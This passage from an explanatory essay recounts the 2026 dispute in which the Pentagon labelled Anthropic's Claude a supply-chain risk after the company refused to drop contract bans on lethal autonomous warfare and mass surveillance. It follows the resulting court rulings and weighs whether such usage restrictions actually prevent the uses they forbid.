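The US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, was an unusual customer because it had no need to hide what it wanted and had enough power to demand that Anthropic change its terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account, Anthropic had relaxed its rules for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

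In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

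Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost two to one on September 25. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

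On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of mid-November, the September ruling still stood.

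The dispute is fairly good evidence that a usage restriction can matter to a customer that takes its contracts seriously. If the Pentagon had thought it could ignore the two prohibitions, it would have had little reason to fight over them. It may not have planned to do either of the forbidden things, and may have objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions. Its complaint that Anthropic could influence the models suggests that it also took Anthropic's power to enforce the prohibitions seriously.

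But the restriction applied only while the government wanted to use Claude. Once Anthropic refused to change its terms, the government could remove Claude and buy a model from a developer with looser ones. If the military then uses that model for the same purpose, Anthropic has kept Claude out of it without preventing the use. The company may reasonably think that worthwhile, since it is responsible for its own product and other developers might follow its example. To prevent the use, Congress or the courts would have to limit what the government may lawfully do with any model.
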